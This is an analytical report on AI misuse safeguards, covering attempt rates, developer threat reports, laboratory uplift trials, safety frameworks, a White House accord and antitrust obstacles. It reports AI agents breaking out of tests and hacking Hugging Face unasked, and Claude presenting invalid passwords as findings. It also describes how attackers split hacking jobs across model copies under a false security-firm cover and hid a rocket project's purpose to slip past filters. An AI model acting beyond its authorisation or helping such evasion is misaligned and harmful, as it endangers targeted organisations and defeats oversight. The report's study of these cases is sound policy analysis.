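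For a competent criminal group, the safeguards mostly cause delay. Given enough time, experts have almost always found a way through them, and UK AISI expects strong defences to give society time to prepare rather than to stop all misuse. Project Glasswing gives a rough idea of how much time. Mythos Preview appeared in April, and Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model that roughly matched Mythos Preview's successor at hacking, followed in early November. For about seven months, as far as anyone knows, people could get AI with that level of hacking skill only from a developer that had vetted them or was filtering their requests.

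If the safeguards fail, the developer still has a record and can still act. Toh and Jain accept that tiered access will not end misuse, but they value it because the developer can still monitor users, remove them and repair the model. Anthropic showed how far this power extends in the June suspension, when it withdrew a model from what it said were hundreds of millions of people at once. A record made after the event helps much more against repeated fraud or espionage than against a single attack with a pathogen.

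The protection also shrinks as other models improve. On Anthropic's draft scale, a jailbreak matters only if it gives attackers something they can't get elsewhere, so the release of Kimi K3.1 Pro made many possible jailbreaks of Fable 5 less serious.

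## How many people try, and how much AI helps them

A safeguard that takes an expert seven hours to get past is good protection if hardly anybody wants to cause mass death, but much worse if thousands of people do. The earlier calculations used invented values for the number of would-be attackers, the share who get past the safeguards and the share who can then carry out the plan. There is limited evidence on the number of would-be attackers and the share who can carry out the plan.

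### A rich cult that kept failing

Aum Shinrikyo, an apocalyptic Japanese cult, is the best-documented private group to have tried to kill people with biological weapons. It had thousands of members, including trained scientists, and far more money than most terrorist groups. *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and Leighton, 2011) reconstructs the cult's weapons work. According to NTI's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, that reconstruction drew on long interviews with key members, including some on death row.

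The Strategist's *Aum Shinrikyo's legacy of toxic terror* describes how the cult opened a weapons laboratory in 1990 after failing to win influence through elections. It made large amounts of botulinum toxin and sprayed it from trucks near the Imperial Palace, the parliament and American military bases. The toxin was harmless, and nobody noticed the attacks. By 1992 the cult had switched to anthrax, and in 1993 it released spores over a neighbourhood. Residents complained of a smell and some pets died, but no people were hurt. The cult was more successful with chemical weapons. On 20 March 1995 it released the nerve agent sarin in the Tokyo underground, killing 13 people and injuring more than 5,500, according to Zanders's *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists*.

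Danzig thinks the Aum cult failed with biological weapons because biology takes practice, whereas a trained chemist can follow a recipe. CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011) quotes him as saying at the study's launch, "You need to have a hands-on feel for growing bacteria in a lab." An AI model can't give anyone that feel directly, but it might have helped Aum work out why its batches were failing. Troubleshooting is the help OpenAI expects a would-be weapon-maker to need.

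Bleek, in *CNS Issue Brief*, concludes that repeated failure did not dissuade the cult. A few refusals from a chatbot would probably not have dissuaded it either. But Bleek found only one other known case of a non-state attempt to make and spread anthrax or an airborne biological weapon. In 2001, somebody posted letters containing anthrax to American media and politicians, killing five people. The FBI concluded that the sender was a scientist at a US Army biodefence laboratory, who would have had little need for a chatbot's help.

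Two attempts in about twenty years among about six billion people is one attempt per 60 billion person-years. The earlier calculations used a rate 600 times as high, with one person in 100 million giving a catastrophic instruction each year. At the historical rate, a billion AI users would produce one attempt about every 60 years. People have overestimated this danger before. *A review of the question of WMD terrorism* (2019) reports that several senior American public figures and political scientists predicted a mass-casualty attack with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons within five or ten years. No attack on the scale they feared has happened in the decades since.

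The low figure deserves little weight for two reasons. Bleek's count leaves out groups that wanted such weapons but never spread one, such as al-Qaeda, and any attempt that failed as quietly as Aum's first. More importantly, it measures how many people tried when trying was very hard. Some people who would like to cause mass death presumably never start because they expect to fail, and they could decide to try if a capable AI were available to help. Nobody knows how many such people there are.

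Governments are different because some probably have weapons programmes already. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5’s biology safeguards* cites a 2026 American intelligence assessment that several states likely maintain offensive biological and chemical programmes.

### What Anthropic found on its own service

Developers can see some of the people who ask their models for dangerous help. In June 2026 Anthropic published an analysis of 832 accounts it had banned for misusing its models for hacking. It banned more accounts over the same period, but analysed only those it knew enough about to study the attackers' techniques. Among these accounts, attackers were increasingly using AI in the later and harder stages of a break-in.

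Anthropic's September report describes individual operations chosen because they were notable and new, not because they were typical. In one, affiliates of the criminal group ShinyHunters broke into a software company and took data belonging to roughly 200 of its customers. One affiliate collected over 2,100 sets of login tokens in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. In another, a Russian espionage group had AI agents check whether security products could detect its malware and rebuild the malware until the products could not detect it.

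In a third operation, a cell in northern Yemen used several copies of Claude in place of software engineers. One wrote guidance code for rockets, another did research and a third reviewed the code. The safeguards blocked many of the cell's requests, but its members hid what the software was for and split the work across sessions. They test-fired a guided rocket, which appears to have failed, and asked Claude within hours what had gone wrong.

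In biology, by contrast, Anthropic describes five cases, all involving working scientists, and does not claim that any of them intended harm. Their work could have led to either medicines or weapons, so it is unclear whether their requests were dangerous instructions. A search of 30 days of activity linked to adversarial state institutions found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

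Two of the five cases give direct evidence of how well restrictions work. In one, a researcher planning experiments on bird flu exchanged thousands of messages with Claude, but filters on the stronger models limited the researcher to the weakest ones, which mostly gave clerical help. Restrictions worked less well in the second case. A platform serving virologists in countries where Anthropic does not offer its models got around the block, and used a competitor's model for questions Claude would refuse. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator returned within days.

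### The hacking campaign of September 2025

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) is the fullest public account of a single operation. It covers the Chinese campaign described earlier. The attackers targeted roughly 30 organizations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them.

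The operators had built a framework around Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The framework divided each attack into small technical jobs, such as scanning a server or checking whether a password worked, and handed them to separate copies of the model. Each job looked legitimate by itself. The operators claimed to work for genuine cybersecurity firms.

A person named a target. Claude mapped the target's network, looked for flaws, then wrote and tested code to exploit one. In one example from Anthropic, these steps took Claude one to four hours, and a person took two to ten minutes to review the findings and approve the attack. Claude then collected passwords, tried them on other machines, copied databases and sorted the contents by their value to an intelligence service. It also kept notes, which let the operators hand a compromised network to another team.

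At its busiest, the operation sent several requests a second, far faster than a person could type them. Claude sometimes reported passwords that did not work or presented public information as a discovery, so the operators had to check everything it gave them.

The cover story worked until the persistence of the activity triggered Anthropic's detection systems. Investigators then spent ten days mapping the operation, banning accounts as they found them and warning the affected organisations. Anthropic does not give a date for the first attack, so outsiders cannot tell how long the group went unnoticed.

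Many security specialists were unimpressed. heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack* quotes the researcher Daniel Card, who called the report "a marketing stunt", and Kevin Beaumont, who complained that Anthropic had published none of the technical traces that other defenders could check for. Dan Tentler, founder of the security firm Phobos Group, doubted that the attackers could get more out of the models than anyone else. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Anthropic's competitor Meta, told a worried senator that he was being "played by people who want regulatory capture", according to The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts*.

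Beaumont's complaint is still valid, because without those traces outsiders have to take Anthropic's word for most of the story. But later events have undermined the doubts about what AI could do. *Security researchers question whether coding agents allow unprecedented automated attacks* reports several experts' view that agents could not yet carry out multi-step tasks without human help. Eight months later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without anyone asking them to.

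The critics had a stronger point when they asked how much difference the AI had made. Anthropic's estimate that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work does not answer that question, because an ordinary scanning program also does most of the work of scanning. Uplift depends on what the same group would have achieved with its own staff and the free hacking tools it was already using. It might have managed a similar number of break-ins, but more slowly and with more people. The gain may be modest for a well-staffed state agency and is probably much larger for someone with no staff. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that this way of working had since spread to every class of attacker it investigated, including lone individuals.

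### Why the reports undercount

A developer's threat report covers only cases that the developer caught on its own models and chose to publish. Someone who runs Kimi K3.1 Pro on rented hardware, or whose questions looked innocent enough to pass, will not appear in any such report. Anthropic observes that attackers who state their malice openly tend to be unsophisticated, so the easiest cases to count are probably the least dangerous.

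Developers can also fail to monitor how their models are used. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, about 50,000 contractors who rated or tested Claude's answers used it without the biology filters. The setting that turned off the filters also turned off logging. Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, often too loosely to stop even an attacker with basic technical training. Nothing suggests that any contractor was planning an attack, but the missing logs make it hard to rule out.

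Counting accounts can also mislead in the other direction. Anthropic linked nine accounts to a Russian team that was building a swarm of attack drones, but eight were used only for ordinary freelance work. One account in the biology cases belonged to a reseller with more than a dozen unrelated customers. The reports are therefore good evidence that serious people try, and of what they try, but they can't provide the number of attackers that the formula needs. They contain almost nothing about people who want to kill at random on a huge scale.

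### Novices in a laboratory

Researchers have measured how much AI helps better than they have measured how many people try. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran the largest public trial in a real laboratory, described in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly gave 77 of them the internet plus the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters off. The other 76 had only the internet.

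Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. They worked alone on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was a type used in gene therapy. The participants had no instructions, and had to work out the methods and pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The main measure was how many completed the three core tasks, which were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus.

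Four of the 77 people with AI succeeded (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Chance could easily produce a difference this small. But with so few successes, the trial could also have missed a large effect. The 95% confidence interval runs from AI cutting the success rate by about three-quarters to AI multiplying it by 2.6.

Other results from the trial suggest that AI helped somewhat. More people with AI succeeded at growing cells (69% against 55%), and they did so about six days sooner. They were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimate that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, though the plausible range runs from 0.74 to 2.62. The models often got DNA sequences and reagents wrong, and both groups rated YouTube as their most useful resource.

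The same generation of models helped far more with tasks done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology problems, with up to 13 hours for some of them. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, and beat experts on three of the four tests where a comparison was possible. Almost 90% reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards. The models often scored higher alone than the novices who used them, so the novices were not yet getting the most out of them.

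The two studies are consistent. Models from mid-2025 could supply much of the knowledge that novices lacked, but not the practical skill, and Danzig had blamed Aum's failures on a lack of practical skill. If a factor of 1.4 is about right, AI would have raised the share of attackers able to carry out a plan from, say, 1 in 100 to 1.4 in 100, far less than the rise to 1 in 2 that made the earlier calculations alarming.

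### Judging the newer models

The trial is more than a year old, and models have improved a great deal since. Anthropic defines two levels of danger. A model reaches the lower level, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use known chemical or biological weapons that could cause a catastrophe. It reaches the higher level, CB-2, if a well-funded team could use it in place of the few world-leading specialists needed to develop a new weapon.

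Anthropic treats its recent models as having reached CB-1. It has not proved that they have, but it finds the question hard to settle and prefers to apply the protections anyway. In September 2026 it judged that Claude Mythos 5.1 had not reached CB-2. The evidence was mixed:

- On a test of practical virology questions, the model scored 0.58, while human experts averaged 0.22.
- Biologists who tried to plan a catastrophe with its help gave it a median of 2 out of 4, meaning that it saved an expert meaningful time. Two chemists rated it about as useful as a knowledgeable specialist, and a third gave it 0.
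- In an exercise on protecting crops from an engineered disease, teams of general biologists did almost as well as teams with specialists, and seven of the nine participants thought the task impossible without the model.

The model also made errors of scale, presented guesses as figures and reassured users that practical obstacles would not matter. People who knew enough to challenge it usually caught these mistakes, while others carried them forward. Such errors offer some protection against novices, much as Claude's invented passwords slowed down the hackers of 2025, but it would be unwise to count on that protection lasting.

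Judging whether a model has reached CB-2 has been getting harder. In June, Anthropic called its decision that Mythos 5 fell short of the threshold "a much less clear judgment than for previous models", and thought that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. In November, it decided that a new model, Mythos 5.2, also fell short. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthropic's finding that teams given 16 hours with the model would have needed 15 working days to reproduce their results without it, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. But no team's plan scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

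Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, agrees with the decision but wants to know what result would have changed it. He also doubts that such tests would catch a sudden jump in ability before it happened. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* raises a related concern about how much the September decision depended on exercises that take a lot of human labour. The exercises on both models ended with a written plan. Zhang's novices did well at that stage, but Hong's still had most of their work ahead of them. Governments would learn more from repeating the laboratory trial with the models of late 2026 than from another round of expert ratings.

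### Frequent harms and rare catastrophes

The gaps in this evidence matter less for fraud and most hacking than they seem to. Suppose criminals make a million AI-assisted fraud attempts a year, and each costs victims $50 on average. Safeguards that stop half of them would save $25 million. If there are really ten million attempts, the safeguards would still stop half and save $250 million. Developers also see a steady stream of cases to learn from, and Anthropic has updated its filters after each of its investigations.

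For mass-casualty attacks, the same uncertainty can change the overall conclusion. The table applies the formula to a billion users over ten years. Its first row uses the historical rate of attempts, and the others assume that AI makes people a hundred times more likely to try. A success rate of 1 in 20 is roughly that of the novices in Hong's study, who had a stocked laboratory and didn't have to avoid the police, so it is probably too high for a real attacker using 2025 models.

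| Attempts per year | Share who pass the safeguards | Share who can carry out the plan | Expected successes in ten years | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.017 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 20 | 0.0008 | 0.08% |
| 1.7 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 20 | 0.08 | 8% |
| 1.7 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 2 | 0.8 | 57% |
| 1.7 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 2 | 0.08 | 8% |

Safeguards that stop nine in ten attackers are more than enough in the first row and far too weak in the third, and the evidence on intent and uplift doesn't rule out either row. A success here means that someone completes and uses a weapon, as Aum did with sarin, even if the attack doesn't kill millions.

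Aum also shows how a record of failed attempts could be useful. The cult first released a biological weapon in 1990, and its biological attacks drew little more than complaints about a bad smell. If it had asked a hosted AI model why its toxin and then its anthrax did not work, the developer would have had years before the Tokyo attack to notice and call the police. Nobody would have had that chance if the cult had used an open-weight model on its own computers.

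## Whether competing developers keep to common limits

To detect a customer like Aum Shinrikyo, a developer must pay for filters and reviewers, which also turn away some honest customers. A rival that refuses fewer requests can save that money and take those customers. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, warns that this could become a race to the bottom, in which companies give up safety to win the market. They would all be better off if they cooperated, but each believes it would gain by not cooperating.

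### A game with two companies

Suppose companies A and B sell similar models, and each can either keep strict safeguards or refuse fewer requests. If they choose the same policy, they share the market and earn 100 each. If only one refuses less, customers worth 20 move to it. Each company that refuses less adds a 2% chance of a disaster, such as an attack planned with its model. A disaster would cost each company 600, because the public and governments would turn against the whole industry. The risk added by one company therefore has an expected cost of 12 for each of them.

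| | B stays strict | B refuses less |
|---|---|---|
| A stays strict | A earns 100, B earns 100 | A earns 68, B earns 108 |
| A refuses less | A earns 108, B earns 68 | A earns 76, B earns 76 |

Whatever B does, A earns 8 more by refusing less. B is in the same position, so both refuse less and earn 76 each, although they would have earned 100 each by staying strict. Neither gains customers, and both carry the added risk. The table also leaves out the losses of the disaster's victims, which do not appear in either company's accounts.

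These numbers are invented, and the result depends on them. If only 10 worth of customers moved, both companies would do better to stay strict. The events of 2026 are mixed evidence on whether companies keep to common limits. When Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms in February, OpenAI announced its own deal within hours. But both companies also made their hacking filters stricter that year, accepting that this would annoy honest users. In late September OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns, according to NPR's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company was "pacing our progress, which includes sometimes not training a model".

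### What would change the outcome

Liability is the most direct remedy. Suppose the law made the company whose model the attacker used pay a further 500 after a disaster. At a 2% chance of disaster, that adds an expected cost of 10 to refusing less, which outweighs the gain of 8. But if victims could prove in only half of cases which model the attacker used, the expected cost would fall to 5 and refusing less would be profitable again. A company also cannot pay more than it owns, so liability deters less as the possible disaster gets larger.

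Inspectors can catch violations before they cause a disaster. If they detect half of all violations, a fine of 20 gives each violation an expected cost of 10. But inspectors have to be able to tell a lax filter from a good one, which is hard. A company that refuses fewer biology questions may have weakened its safeguards, or it may have fixed a filter that was wrongly blocking harmless questions.

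*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three proposed federal laws that would each set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, which would test advanced models and could block dangerous ones. One, the MONITOR Act, would require approval before any release. For now, the government has 30-day reviews, which *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) traces to an executive order of June 2026. A review before release can't establish whether a company later loosens its filters when a rival starts taking its customers.

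Reputation and buyers' demands affect how many customers switch suppliers. A bank that fears attacks on its own systems may prefer a supplier known for strict safeguards, and an insurer may insist on one. If losing such buyers took away half of what a lax company expected to gain, staying strict would be more profitable. But most customers never see how a company treats a stranger's request for a weapon, and large buyers can also want fewer restrictions, as the Pentagon did.

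Companies also compete repeatedly. Suppose A and B both stay strict, but each will drop its safeguards for good if the other does. The first to drop them gains 8 once and loses 24 in every later round. Staying strict is better if a company values each round at least a quarter as much as the one before. The threat deters A only if B can find out what A has done and A expects to be competing for some time. A company that thinks the next model will decide the whole contest has little reason to worry about later rounds.

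### What the companies have put in writing

At a summit in Seoul in 2024, leading developers promised to publish safety frameworks, which set out what a company will do if a model becomes dangerous in a particular way. For example, a company might promise not to release a model that could help a novice make a biological weapon until its safeguards reach a certain strength.

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI scored the twelve frameworks that companies had published. They used 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Firm commitments scored higher than phrases like "we may consider". The highest overall score was 34% and the median was 18%. The table gives the overall scores of the eight largest companies and their scores on two of the more relevant parts. "Risk treatment" covers safeguards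 against misuse, protection of the model weights, and measures against loss of control.

| Company | Overall | Risk treatment | Internal audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 41% | 25% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 38% | 0% |
| Meta | 21% | 20% | 0% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 27% | 10% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 28% | 50% |
| Amazon | 18% | 23% | 0% |
| xAI | 16% | 5% | 10% |
| Nvidia | 16% | 14% | 0% |

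The Emirati company G42 scored 24%, though SaferAI had helped to write its framework. Magic, Naver and Cohere scored between 8% and 11%.

The benchmark is demanding, since aviation has had decades to develop its rules. A fairer comparison may be 54%, the score a company would get by copying the best existing promise on every criterion. That is three times the median. At least one competitor has already made each of these promises, so it is hard to argue that they are impractical.

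The developers' promises differ a good deal. OpenAI's board has a safety committee that can review management's decisions, and the board can reverse them. Anthropic has an officer who approves the training and release of models, and promises to test them at fixed intervals. Microsoft promises to retest its models at least every six months. Google DeepMind says more loosely that safeguards "may be updated if deemed necessary". Anthropic and Meta promise to test their safeguards under attack, but Meta promises this only for models it is not considering releasing.

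Outside checks are the weakest part. Only OpenAI and G42 describe any external verification of their safeguards against misuse, and both leave it to their own discretion. No company promises to let outside testers publish their findings without interference. In the game above, B therefore has no reliable way to learn that A has relaxed.

The scores measure what companies have written down, and their practice may be better or worse. Stelling and colleagues point out that xAI released Grok 4 without the report on test results that it had promised in its framework. An earlier draft of that framework set specific limits on capability. Grok 4 exceeded the draft's limits for hacking, and xAI left the limits out of the final version, which it published a month after the model.

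California can now fine a developer up to $1 million for each violation of the developer's own framework. That is a small sum for a company with billions in revenue, and the law doesn't clearly define a violation. The law also gives companies a reason to write vague frameworks, because a company that makes fewer specific commitments is harder to fine.

When SaferAI made its assessment, Mistral and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) had not published the frameworks they promised in Seoul. DeepSeek and Alibaba, both capable developers, had never agreed to write one.

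### Permission to relax

Stelling and colleagues found that several companies measure the risk of their own models relative to competitors' models. OpenAI and Meta, for instance, track a risk only if it is "net new" and meets other conditions. If a rival has already released an equally dangerous model, a company can argue that its own adds little risk.

OpenAI's framework of April 2025 explicitly allows the company to lower its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

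Anthropic's May 2025 policy, which SaferAI scored, had a similar exception. If a competitor passed one of the policy's danger thresholds without equivalent protection, Anthropic might lower its own safeguards, but it would acknowledge the risk and press the US government to regulate. The policy that replaced it in February 2026 separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic reasons that if a careful developer stops alone, less careful ones will set the pace.

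There is a good argument for such exceptions. Once attackers can get the same help elsewhere, a company that keeps refusing loses customers and prevents few attacks. But the exceptions also let one careless company lower everyone's standards. Suppose each company may release a model up to 10% riskier than its riskiest rival's. After ten releases, the newest model could be 2.6 times as risky as the riskiest model at the start, without any company breaking its own rules. OpenAI's condition that it stay safer than the rival prevents it from leading such a decline, but it could still lower its standards as rivals lower theirs.

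An exception that lets a company relax its limits when a rival lapses would be safer if an outside body had to confirm the lapse. Currently, the company that would gain from relaxing its limits also decides whether it may do so.

### The White House accord

The companies' most prominent joint promise is a voluntary accord of about 400 words, published as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence and also known as the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". President Trump signed it at the White House on 29 September 2026 with six executives: Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia.

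Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the four layers of control that it asks for:

- Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, including risks involving cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. They should also keep models from hacking into systems "in unintended ways".
- An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
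- An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company acts.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. The accord creates no legal duties or penalties, though it allows that governments might one day turn its terms into law. Trump called it "morally binding".

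Zuckerberg reportedly wrote the first draft of the accord. Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*, says Zuckerberg circulated it before the lunch where the executives agreed to it. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended, but neither company signed.

The accord had no timetable until December, when the six companies accepted some dates. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a plan for technical controls. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027, and each company will aim to hold a first board review by then. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors have no binding deadline for finishing their work.

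The accord's provision on reviews would be a real change for some signatories. OpenAI, Meta and Nvidia all scored zero for internal audit in SaferAI's assessment. For others, the provision mostly restates existing practice, since Anthropic's framework already included roughly annual outside reviews. Those reviews covered whether the company had followed its procedures, but not whether the procedures worked. The accord calls for reviews of whether they work, which are harder to do and more useful.

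Very little of the accord concerns what users ask for. It came after several companies admitted that their models had broken out of tests and hacked other organisations, and most of its language addresses that problem. The clause on hacking covers only unintended access, so it does not apply to a break-in that a user ordered. Only the mention of cyber, biological and chemical risks clearly covers dangerous instructions, and it calls on companies to monitor what their models can do. None of the four layers requires a company to refuse a request, check a customer's identity or report a suspicious account. An auditor could still examine the filters that block dangerous requests, if the company counts them among its controls.

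An older set of voluntary commitments, the Biden White House's *Ensuring Safe Secure and Trustworthy AI* (2023), was more direct and listed misuse among the dangers that companies would check for through internal and external testing. Amazon and Microsoft accepted these commitments. The companies meant them to last until regulation covered the same issues. Federal regulation has not yet done so, so the commitments still apply by their own terms. Few people mentioned them when the new accord appeared.

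Trump's own answer to misuse was punishment. He told reporters that he expected people to use the models for good, but said of those who do not, "I believe we are going to nab them", and named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA. Duball notes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Trump did not mention the Federal Trade Commission, which polices companies' treatment of consumers.

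### Self-policing or liability

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, gave the accord qualified approval. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, calls it "in many ways a positive step" towards a standard for self-regulation, but thinks it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered. Self-regulation has some advantages, because companies can change a shared standard in weeks and know more than legislators about which safeguards work.

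Even the signatories were restrained about the accord. Amodei called it "a start", and Musk said the executives had agreed to "grading each other's homework", according to AFP's *What's in Trump's AI deal and who has reacted?* (2026). The French lawyer Eric Barbry asked who would punish a company that did not comply, and pointed out that an audit does not stop an incident. But he thought the accord had some value, because companies cannot easily ignore a public promise while calls for regulation are growing.

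Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center wants "robust legal liability", regulation and a change in the race itself. He told NPR that developers make unsafe decisions and the American public bears the consequences. The accord barely changes the game's payoffs. It makes a lapse somewhat easier to discover and more embarrassing, but a company that refuses fewer requests still keeps the customers and bears only part of the harm.

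Developers already face some legal risk. Before going public, Anthropic warned investors that it might face "significant and unpredictable legal claims", partly because nobody knows which laws apply to harm caused by chatbots. OpenAI faces a class action over the attack on Hugging Face. The plaintiffs say the company broke a California computer-crime law and that the agents' autonomy is no defence.

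That lawsuit will not settle who pays for deliberate misuse, because there was no criminal user to blame in the Hugging Face case. When there is one, the developer can argue that the user caused the harm, and a court must decide whether better safeguards would have prevented it. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang's proposal to presume developers partly responsible would make such cases easier for plaintiffs to win. It would also make developers more cautious with honest users, because they would have to pay for an attack they enabled but not for delaying a vaccine.

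### Warnings between companies

Companies can protect one another by sharing what they learn about attackers, and the Frontier Model Forum is the main channel. Its members in late 2025 were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025 it announced an agreement that lets members share information about threats, weaknesses and worrying capabilities.

Sharing warnings about new jailbreaks is easier to sustain than a limit on refusals. A company that warns its rivals loses little, because few customers choose a model for its resistance to one jailbreak. It gains if the warning prevents a disaster that would hurt the whole industry, and it may receive a useful warning in return. But each company is tempted to take warnings without giving any, since admitting a weakness can be embarrassing.

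Felstead reports that very little about how the arrangement works is public. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how many warnings the companies send, how quickly they send them, or whether the recipients act on them. The arrangement is also voluntary, and its membership only partly matches the accord's. Nvidia and xAI signed the accord but were not on the Forum's list, while Amazon and Microsoft were members but did not sign. Most of the open-weight developers whose models an attacker might use have joined neither the Forum nor the accord.

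Companies can also test each other's models directly, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in a 2025 trial. Felstead proposes more joint testing, shared reports of incidents and near misses, and agreements to pause if a model passes a danger threshold. Joint testing would help expose hidden lapses, because a rival has the skill to find a weak safeguard and a reason to look for one.

### When to call the police

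A developer's warning to another company may keep someone off its service, but only the police can search the person's home. In most cases developers decide for themselves when to contact the police. The February 2026 shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, drew attention to how OpenAI had made that decision, when press reports revealed that it had banned the attacker's account in June 2025 without alerting police.

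OpenAI said it had considered referring the account but had not seen the credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm that its rules then required. After the shooting, it told the Canadian government that it had loosened those rules and would now refer such an account. Nobody can know whether an earlier report would have prevented the attack. The case is more about a missed warning than about uplift, because a shooting takes little technical help. But a developer that found a user planning to make a pathogen would also have to decide whether to report them.

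If a company lowers its threshold for reporting users to the police, it will report more future attackers but also more innocent people. Suppose it bans 10,000 accounts a year for violent content, and ten of those users would go on to attack somebody. If it reports all 10,000, the police receive 1,000 names for each attacker and will probably miss most of the attackers. If it reports only the 100 most alarming accounts, and these include five of the attackers, the police receive 20 names for each one but don't hear about the other five. These figures are invented, and no developer has published the real ones.

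Many people tell chatbots things they would not tell anyone else, so a company known for calling the police may lose users to one that does not. A legal duty to report would remove this competitive advantage among the companies it covered. Banks must already report suspicious payments, and in parts of the United States, therapists must act when a patient seriously threatens an identifiable person. A rule for AI companies could adopt the narrow standard used for therapists, but also cover serious attempts to make weapons capable of mass casualties, since waiting until the threat is imminent may be too late.

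American officials have so far concentrated on reports about models rather than users. In October the White House task force that oversees the accord told developers to report rogue behaviour by their models, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). That would cover an agent that breaks into a company unasked, but not a customer who keeps asking how to break into one.

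### The antitrust obstacle

Competition law makes common limits harder to agree on, because it exists to stop rivals from agreeing to limit what they sell. According to Felstead, cooperation on safety might look unlawful because it could restrict output, fix prices, divide up the market or reveal commercially sensitive information. An agreement to delay dangerous models restricts output almost by definition. Even a weak case can deter companies from cooperating, since defending it takes years and lawyers will advise them not to talk to each other.

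In 2000, American regulators issued guidelines recognising that competitors sometimes need to collaborate and that this can benefit consumers, but they withdrew the guidelines in 2024. That year, Anthropic asked for new guidance on what safety coordination the law permits.

On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. According to the Associated Press, they claim that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown in AI development. The plaintiffs will need to show that there was an agreement, because companies may lawfully reach the same conclusion separately. A signed pact on Pachocki's "common limits" would be much easier to challenge in court than public remarks.

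Amodei asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver to cover safety talks. Altman replied that safety work need not wait for one. Each may be right about a different kind of work. A company can strengthen its own filters without talking to anyone, and a warning about a jailbreak has little to do with prices or output. Without legal protection, it is much riskier for companies to jointly promise not to train or release a certain kind of model, or to share a list of banned customers, which could look like a boycott.

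Felstead considers two remedies. One is new laws modelled on existing frameworks for information sharing and joint research, and the other is guidance from regulators. A broad legal exemption could let the largest developers use safety as an excuse to keep out smaller rivals or slow their own spending. Regulators could use guidance to specify in advance what companies may share, such as jailbreaks, attack methods and test results, and what they may not, such as prices and launch dates. But guidance would not bind private plaintiffs like the subscribers who sued in September, so companies planning a joint limit on capability would still have reason to want a law.

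## Whether governments can agree on limits and enforce them

A company can abandon a voluntary promise much more easily than it can avoid the law of a country where it does business. Governments have seldom used the law against dangerous instructions. They did so most clearly after people told Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, to undress strangers in photographs.

### From Grok to a European ban

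On 29 December 2025, Musk's social network X, where Grok answers requests in public, gave users a feature for altering real photos. It could remove people's clothes or put them in sexual poses, according to Newswav's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images*. Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in nine days, and The New York Times' *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (2026) conservatively estimated that 1.8 million of them sexualised women.

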